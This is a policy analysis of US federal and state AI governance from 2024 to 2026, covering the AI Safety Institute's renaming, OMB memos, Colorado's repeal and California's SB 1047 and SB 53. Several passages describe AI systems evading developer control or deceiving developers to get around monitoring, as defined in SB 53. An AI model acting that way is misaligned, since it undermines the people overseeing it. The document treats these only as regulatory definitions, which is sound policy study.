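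Safeguards against misuse became stricter on paper in one area, the purchase of synthetic DNA and RNA. Biden's order had made federal research funding conditional on buying from providers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and it let providers attest that they did so. The plan keeps this condition, adds that providers should verify their customers, and calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". These requirements apply to laboratories and DNA suppliers, not to AI developers.

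Loss of control is harder to find in the plan, which contains no scenario in which a system deceives its developer or escapes oversight. The plan does have a section on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, and adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. The plan doesn't define control, but safety researchers usually use "AI control" to mean methods that keep a system from doing harm even if it is trying to get around them.

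The section describes the cause of the problem much as a safety researcher would. It states that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain a particular output, which makes behaviour hard to predict. It concludes that the government can't rely on such systems in defense, where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, and an event at which outside experts would test systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also gives unpredictability in high-stakes security uses as the section's rationale.

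So the plan kept the cause and part of the remedy from the loss of control framing but replaced the harm, which is partial survival at most. Still, a researcher studying whether a model was concealing its reasoning could probably have applied for the funding. Another section calls for agencies to prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services. It covers accidents as well as attacks but doesn't call for companies to report them.

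The plan is far more direct about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It told NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The drafters named the problem definitions they wanted deleted, and these were the ones closest to the civil rights framing. They left those on catastrophic harm alone and did not ask NIST to remove the framework's material on safety.

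Groups that worked on AI risk liked much of the AI Action Plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) put the section on frontier evaluations first, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie listed seven proposals in the plan that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier shared with the administration, including model evaluations and research on interpretability and control. An advocacy group has reasons to exaggerate its success, and the administration may have already had the same ideas, but the list is consistent with Kingdon's account of specialists whose proposals outlast an election.

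### Did only the label change?

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported in June 2025 that the office's new name signalled a shift away from safety, but that its primary role "appears to be more or less the same". The office could test models only by agreement with their developers, both before and after the change. The article adds that the administration had kept other Biden policies, such as the use of federal land for data centres.

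This reading is stronger if we judge the AISI of 2024 by its tests instead of its mission statement. Its two published evaluations dealt mostly with national security, and Biden's final instructions to it came in a national security memorandum. Covington suggested in November 2024 that Trump might continue parts of Biden's policy. On this view, Lutnick saved the technical work by removing the word "safety", which covered not only nerve agents but also biased diagnostic tools, an issue Trump wanted nothing to do with.

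The other reading is that the office stopped protecting the public and started competing with China. The best evidence for this is the tasks that Lutnick added. An office that measures "the state of international AI competition" and pushes for American dominance of technical standards has a stake in how American companies do. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified the duty to oppose foreign regulation as a new focus, although it noted that the AISI had also discussed a level playing field for companies with allied governments. The Action Plan also fits this reading, since it calls for CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and for allies to adopt American AI. Janet Egan, in comments that CNAS (2025) collected, described the wider strategy as a shift from restricting American AI technology abroad to actively promoting it.

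The staffing evidence is mixed. The AISI lost its director and its staff feared deep cuts, but the plan later made recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for several agencies, including CAISI. It also gave CAISI a part in more than a dozen recommended actions, from standards for secure data centres to incident response. That is a lot of work for a small office, and neither Lutnick's statement nor the plan specified a budget for it. Patashnik and Zelizer's warning about programmes that lose their resources applies here, since an office without enough resources can fail to carry out its mandate even if nobody repeals it.

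CAISI's evaluations from 2025 support both readings. On 30 September it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found the DeepSeek models weaker, less secure and more likely to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is what one would expect from an office devoted to competition, but the tests also covered standard safety questions, such as whether attackers could hijack an AI agent and whether simple tricks could get a model to answer malicious requests. CAISI also kept testing American systems. OpenAI reported in September that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed.

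For much of this work, it makes little practical difference whether the purpose is to protect the public or to compete with China. A test of whether a chatbot helps novices make a pathogen protects the public even if the official who orders it is concerned with China. The purpose matters when a danger has little to do with a rival, as with harm to individuals, an American model that escapes its developer's control, or a foreign safety rule that binds American companies. In each case, Lutnick's June statement fits the competitive purpose better. The Action Plan restored a little of the concern about control, but only to make weapons and other government systems reliable.

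The view that only the label changed is therefore about right for the misuse framing but wrong for the rest of the AISI's mandate. The government's own tests had already narrowed under Biden more than that view assumes, which left Lutnick less to remove. In 2026, CAISI reached agreements with more companies and later lost influence.

### The consortium loses the word

The AISI's consortium kept "Safety" in its name for almost a year after the institute lost it. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to the Action Plan, which had asked NIST to use the consortium for a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". By then the consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280. FedScoop also found that NIST had published no records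 of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so its survival on paper is little evidence of what it did in the meantime.

NIST hardly changed its description of who could join its AI consortium. In 2023 it opened the consortium to "all organizations interested in AI safety" that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) says the consortium is open to "all interested organizations" that can contribute the same things. The consortium's purpose changed more, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists promoting US-developed AI among the consortium's aims.

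NIST wrote that much of the earlier work would continue, and it planned six task groups, none of them about loss of control. One restarts the old group on chemical and biological security. Another, titled "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", will study misinformation, a subject the Action Plan had told NIST to remove from its risk framework. The group's stated goal, though, is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and NIST will run it with the intelligence agencies' research arm.

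NIST also tightened its control over what members say. The amended agreement gives them a fixed statement about their participation, which refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and forbids any further public comment on the consortium. Members must send NIST the draft of any opinion article before publishing it.

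## Bias, fairness and civil rights after the reversal

Biden's order covered biased AI systems as well as weapons and loss of control, and Trump revoked the whole order at once. The civil rights framing survived much less well than the catastrophic misuse framing, so the reversal looks like more than a change of names. Still, the administration kept more of the protections than one would expect from its attacks on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI).

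### The government's own use of AI

The strongest part of Biden's civil rights policy on AI applied to federal agencies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), memorandum M-24-10 from the White House budget office (OMB), required agencies to identify two overlapping kinds of AI use. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

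In March 2025 a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) urged the budget office to keep the public inventories of agencies' AI uses and the minimum practices for both kinds of system. It used the new administration's vocabulary, calling the provisions safeguards for "American leadership" in AI.

The budget office's director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 on 3 April with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). He merged M-24-10's two categories into "high-impact AI", which covers systems with significant effects on civil rights, privacy, health, safety, government services, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, and access to things like housing, credit and jobs. Most systems in the old categories also fall under the new one. The definition no longer mentions equal opportunity, the environment or voting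 infrastructure.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required, except in small pilots |
| Impact assessment | Required, with special attention to underserved communities | Required, including effects on civil rights |
| Independent review inside the agency | Required | Required |
| Comparison of results across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not mentioned |
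| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not mentioned |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Choice of a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public involvement | Consultation with affected communities | A way to submit feedback |
| Systems that don't comply | Agency must stop using them | Agency must stop using them |

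The most serious loss is the requirement to compare outcomes across groups. Suppose a fraud-detection tool wrongly flags one ethnic group's benefit claims twice as often as everyone else's. Under M-24-10, officials had to look for that difference. The budget office also recommended checking whether neutral-looking data, such as a postcode, was standing in for race. If officials couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the tool for decisions. Under M-25-21, they must still watch for effects that may violate civil rights law, but they are not directed to compare groups, and without a comparison they would probably miss the problem. The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal, since people who don't know AI was involved have less reason to challenge its output.

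Some of Vought's changes are only a few words long. M-24-10's list of sources of risk included AI outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". Vought changed this to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic", which drops the explicit reference to effects. He also deleted "equity" from a list of concerns but kept the next word, "fairness".

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) emphasises how much Vought kept, and traces the principles to an order from Trump's first term. The continuity is real in the general rules on testing, review and waivers, but not in the safeguards specific to discrimination. Part of it also had a legal cause. Vought acknowledged that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required the budget office to issue such a memorandum, and he cited the Act when he listed the mitigation of "unlawful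 discrimination" among its purposes. Revoking Biden's order therefore did not remove the statutory basis for this part of the framing.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using their high-impact systems. FedScoop asked 28 of them and found that some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying had become easier. Under M-24-10, only an agency's chief AI officer could exempt a use on the presumed list, and the officer had to document a risk assessment first and report the exemption to the budget office within 30 days. Vought let another "appropriate agency official" make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

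### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan appeared, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It describes DEI as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers can build into AI. Its examples all concern the output of chatbots and image generators. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another had refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other races. None involves the decisions about jobs, loans and homes that most concerned Biden.

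The order lets agencies buy only large language models built on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers don't intentionally encode partisan judgments in its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump confined the rule to procurement and wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models work. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

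The rule did reach federal contracts. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and create a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that agencies can treat some of the disclosures as conditions of payment. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May to apply the guidance to new purchases of language models.

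Trump had already redefined "bias" in January, and in this order he went further by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas he said distort AI. A developer who adjusts a model to correct a racial disparity could now be accused of bias. The order also condemns "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", but as part of DEI. Like Vought's edits, it is compatible with the principle that nobody should treat a person worse because of race, but it abandons the search for systems that produce unequal results without anyone intending them.

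### Colorado repeals its duty before it takes effect

Biden's rules for agencies never bound private employers, lenders or landlords, but Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have. According to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, it required organizations using "high-risk" AI systems to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". This means AI systems disadvantaging people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. The law was written as a consumer protection statute, but the main harm it addressed was discrimination.

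The state postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state attorney general to block the law, claiming that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. The attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, pending a replacement.

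Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated technology used to make "consequential decisions" about people. Constangy lists its main subjects as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement removes the duty to prevent discrimination, and CFO Dive reports that it also removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Other civil rights laws still apply to a biased decision, but a company no longer has a separate duty to look for the bias in advance.

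Pressure from Washington was only part of the reason Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws (including Executive Order 14365) and the European Union's decision to delay its AI Act. The European agreement came only in May 2026, too late to have prompted the committee that recommended Colorado's changes. Polis, a Democrat, had wanted to revisit the 2024 law since it passed because of its possible effects on innovation and competition. The replacement also had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

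### Disclosure in Connecticut, labour rights in California

Connecticut's SB 5 followed several years of argument in the state over how to regulate AI. The legislature passed it on 1 May 2026 under the title "An Act Concerning Online Safety", as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May and announced it two days later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, the law has 39 sections, on subjects including companion chatbots, social media, employment tools and protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

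The clearest duty in the employment sections is disclosure. Employers must tell workers and job applicants when they use automated tools in employment decisions. The notice must cover the types of personal data the tool uses and where they come from, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). The duty applies to tools deployed from October 2027. Law firms disagree about whether the law also deals with discrimination. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of Holland & Knight, write that it "does not address" algorithmic discrimination and requires no risk assessments. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the law's definition of that term, which has an exception for systems used solely to test for bias or to widen a pool of applicants.

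California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is a labour law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Most of its protections apply when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. From July 2027, a person must check the system's output against the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading, as the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. The employer must also give the employee written notice. The law therefore still allows an AI system to recommend a dismissal if a person can corroborate the recommendation, even if only from the data the system used.

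The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. In a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, the federation's president spoke of "the dignity of work", and McNerney said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". McNerney was talking about managers who defer to software, though his wording resembles the language of loss of control. Newsom likewise presented the law as protection for workers and families, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

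Discrimination is a smaller part of the Act, which bans using automated systems to infer a worker's protected status. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests that complaints about biased layoff tools at Meta may have helped motivate California's new worker laws. The tools had allegedly selected a disproportionate number of people who had taken medical leave. This link is speculative, but it shows how a complaint about bias can support a labour bill.

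Newsom had vetoed a broader version, SB 7, in October 2025. He shared its author's concerns but considered the rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). SB 7 would have covered hiring, promotion and nearly every other employment decision. Its successor leaves out hiring, one of the three areas where AI was already harming people, according to Biden's order.

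Human review was easier to keep than a duty to prevent discrimination. Vought's memorandum, Colorado's replacement law and California's Act all include human review. A company can provide it without measuring how different groups fare, and supporters can defend it as fairness to consumers or respect for workers. But it is a weaker remedy for bias, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can correct an obvious mistake but can't easily tell that the system makes it more often for women or older workers.

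### Children and companion chatbots

While states were retreating from regulating algorithmic discrimination, they were adopting laws on companion chatbots, AI systems designed to act as a friend or partner. In *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, Mithani (2025) recounts that California's SB 243, signed in 2025, followed cases in which people, especially teenagers, died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot that did not intervene. The law requires companies to tell users that the companion isn't a person, have a protocol for responding to suicide and self-harm, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors.

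Connecticut became the seventh state with such a law, after New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026). Republicans govern Idaho and Iowa, and Democrats govern the other five. Connecticut's version requires operators to detect expressions of self-harm and prevent outputs that encourage it, as Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* explains. In September 2026 Newsom signed another California law, which requires chatbot operators to assess risks before release.

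Agreement on the problem did not always lead to strict rules. Mithani reports that two child-safety groups, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it.

Child safety partly replaced fairness as the framing for legislators who wanted to act on harm from products already in use, but the two address different problems. The fairness framing is about how institutions' decisions treat different groups, while the chatbot laws are about a product's direct effect on the person using it. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm equally among users of every race and sex would pass a test for disparities and still do the harm these legislators feared. Teenagers' deaths and long-standing worries about social media explain the new laws better than any change in views about discrimination.

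### Did catastrophic risk crowd out fairness?

Some fairness advocates argue that the catastrophic-risk framing displaced theirs. Legislators, officials and funders can deal with only a few AI problems at a time, and an engineered pandemic is more frightening than faulty tenant-screening software. The catastrophic framing may also suit AI companies, which can agree that a future model might be dangerous without changing a product that discriminates now. By 2025, these advocates argue, officials already saw AI safety as a national security matter, and few people in power were ready to defend other concerns such as fairness.

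Some evidence supports this. Even under Biden, the AI Safety Institute's published evaluations covered biology and cyberattacks but not discrimination. Britain's institute gave up work on bias under a Labour government, which was unlikely to be motivated by opposition to American diversity programmes, though Washington may have influenced the decision. The timing fits the argument less well. The strongest rules based on the fairness framing, M-24-10 and Colorado's law, came in March and May 2024, within seven months of the British summit on frontier AI, so fairness was still doing well if the two framings were competing for attention.

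The opposing explanation is partisan hostility to diversity policy, and for the federal government it is much more convincing. Trump issued an executive order aimed at this framing, and his officials told NIST which terms to delete, whereas a framing that has been crowded out should fade through neglect. Vought also removed "equity" but not "fairness", which fits an objection to one side's vocabulary.

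Partisanship explains what happened in the states less well. Polis and Newsom are Democrats, and their stated objections were about innovation, competition and excessive breadth. The cost of compliance is a simpler explanation. Colorado's original law would have imposed duties on organizations throughout the economy that used high-risk AI, whereas a frontier-model law binds a handful of developers, so many more businesses had a reason to oppose the fairness law, whatever they thought of its purpose.

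Budgets, grants and hearing records could help distinguish crowding out from partisanship. They would show whether staff, money and legislative time moved from bias to catastrophic risk before January 2025, as crowding out implies, or whether work on bias held steady until Trump took office. Another test would be a bill in a Republican-controlled legislature that required companies to compare results across groups but avoided the language of diversity. If it passed, the vocabulary would have been the main obstacle. M-25-21 can't settle this, because Vought removed the comparison along with the vocabulary.

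A third test is to compare Democratic-led states, which holds party control constant. If work on regulating frontier models crowds out fairness bills, those bills should do worse in states where legislators are working on both. California and Connecticut adopted rules on both frontier AI and employment, which is slight evidence against crowding out, but their employment rules are modest and two states are a very small sample.

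## California writes the definition into law

California legislators began turning the catastrophic-risk framing into state law while Biden's order was still in force. Governor Newsom vetoed their first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He signed the second, SB 53, a year later, eight months after Trump revoked the order. SB 53 covers all three dangers that Biden's order named, each in different words.

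### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that the bill drew on concepts from Biden's order. The bill also reused the order's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

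The bill defined "critical harms" as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, and "other grave harms" of similar severity. The cyberattacks and crimes qualified if they caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill did not treat loss of control as a critical harm in itself, but addressed it by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down and to report, within 72 hours, any unrequested behaviour that made a critical harm more likely.

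The other duties were heavy by later standards. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would oversee the system. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for repeat offences. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million.

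The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) argued that these requirements were "not onerous", because developers already claimed to do most of what the bill asked. In June 2024 the bill required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but by August legislators had softened this to a duty to take "reasonable care".

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the coverage rule. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computation could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing.

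Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he said states had a role in regulating risks to national security. But he also cited the federal AI Safety Institute, which he said was developing guidance on "demonstrable risks to public safety". Eight months later, Lutnick renamed the institute and told it to evaluate "demonstrable risks" to national security, which greatly weakened one of Newsom's reasons for waiting.

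### What the working group recommended

Newsom then convened a working group led by Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July, a week after the US Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report at length in their July analysis of SB 53, so readers can match its recommendations with the bill's clauses.

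The working group's main recommendation was transparency. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and the group wanted AI companies to disclose their internal risk assessments and how they acted on them, both of which SB 53 requires. The group also warned that capable systems may learn to get around oversight before anyone releases them, and the law accordingly covers models that a company uses only internally. The group proposed mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 provides for both.

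The group also recommended protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that violates a company's own policy but not the law. SB 53 partly closes this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published safety framework.

Another recommendation was to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as a search engine. SB 53 reflects this by excluding harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. But SB 1047 already had a similar exclusion, so the idea did not originate with the report.

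Chayes and colleagues warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above a set threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the warning when they asked for amendments. The law also keeps the 10^26 threshold, the kind of rule Newsom had criticised in his veto. He probably found it easier to accept once the attached duties were lighter.

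### The definitions in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training through rewards), so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

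Biden's order had defined dangerous models partly by their abilities. California dropped that test and defined the models its law covers by computation. It also dropped the order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters and its lower threshold for models trained on biological data. SB 53 covers only models designed for general use, so it excludes a specialised biology model however dangerous it is. Newsom had raised this concern in 2024. The legislature conceded in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

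A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had no products would not count as large.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things listed in the law. The table compares that list with its two predecessors.

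| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon with mass casualties | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Cyberattack | Automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in many targets | Attack on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for | Attack by a model with no meaningful human oversight |
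| Control | Evasion of human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation | Not a listed harm | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Other crimes | Not listed | Most serious crimes, with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Anything else | Open list | "Other grave harms" | Closed list |
| Amount of harm | "Serious risk" | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |

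The order's weapons example focused on who received the help, while California's focused on how good the help was. A model useful only to trained virologists would not match the order's example but could well match California's by giving expert-level assistance. A chatbot that helps a beginner through the easy steps might match the order's example but not California's.

The wording on control changed most. In SB 53, the model itself clearly does the evading, and it no longer has to deceive anyone. An AI agent that openly ignored its instructions could therefore meet the definition if the potential harm were large enough. The legislature also named "loss of control" in its findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks. Federal officials had kept only part of this framing that summer, so it survived more fully in California.

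The cyber clause is narrower than the one in Biden's order. It covers attacks that a model carries out essentially alone, but not those in which a person uses the model as a tool. The clause on crimes comes from SB 1047 and has no equivalent in the order.

Besides publicly available information, the law excludes lawful federal government activity, harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to it, and falls in share value.

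Finally, a "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

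The last item restores deception, which the drafters had removed from the clause on control. It is also the only item that can apply before anyone is harmed.

### What the legislature gave up in September 2025

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved SB 53 by 10 votes to none in July. When it returned on 11 September, the committee (2025) reported that the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns".

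| Provision | July version, as later amended | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty line | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Revenue line | $100 million | $500 million |
| Cyberattack | "Conduct or assist in" one | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control | Reportable for death, injury or financial damage | Reportable for death or injury |
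| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to coverage | Attorney General could make them | Department of Technology can only recommend them |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 broadened the definition, but nearly every other change weakened the bill. The audit requirement was short-lived, as the committee had added it only in July, with a delay until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop.

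The drafters also merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk". In July the bill defined a dangerous capability as a model's "capacity" to do certain things, and a catastrophic risk as a risk of great harm involving a dangerous capability. The final text refers to a model "doing" those things. This may matter little in practice, because companies must still explain how they test for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Two smaller edits could matter more. "Limited human intervention" became "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" became "single incident". A fraud that a model repeats against thousands of victims over a year would fit the July wording much better than the final wording.

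### The remedies

SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators, decides whether to release a model and handles risks from internal use. The law sets no standard for these methods, but the developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

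Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller companies need only include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The report can be part of the "system card" that developers commonly publish with a model. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

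Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. No such general federal rule existed when Newsom signed the law.

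The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The amendments certainly excluded contractors, including the outside testers who may be the first to see a dangerous ability. Employees in other roles are better protected than the title suggests, because California's general whistleblower law still covers people who report illegal conduct, and it is now illegal for a large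 developer to break its published framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation.

### One attack under the definition

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI agent to attack a hospital network, and 60 patients die when equipment fails. The agent runs on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations by a company with $2 billion in annual revenue. The law covers both the model and the company, and the death toll exceeds the law's threshold.

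The outcome then depends on how much the gang supervised the agent. If someone typed a single instruction and left the agent to find the flaw, break in and lock the machines, the model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. In that case, the attack is a critical safety incident, assuming the risk was foreseeable and the model contributed materially. The developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it.

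If gang members instead chose each target and approved each step, humans did oversee the attack, because the law does not require overseers to have good intentions. Read literally, the definition excludes the same 60 deaths. The July wording, "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", applied with or without human oversight, although 60 deaths alone would have fallen short of the July casualty threshold of more than 100.

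If the incident had caused 45 casualties and $900 million in damage, it would have fallen below both thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier model, and its developer would be encouraged, but not required, to report. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have to report but would face no penalty under the Act for failing to. If the agent had escaped the gang's control and injured one nurse, the developer would have to report that injury, because the 50-casualty minimum does not apply to loss of control.

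### The first months in force

The law took effect in January 2026. The largest developers had started on its main requirement before it passed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had all adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, according to Anthropic's letter supporting the bill.

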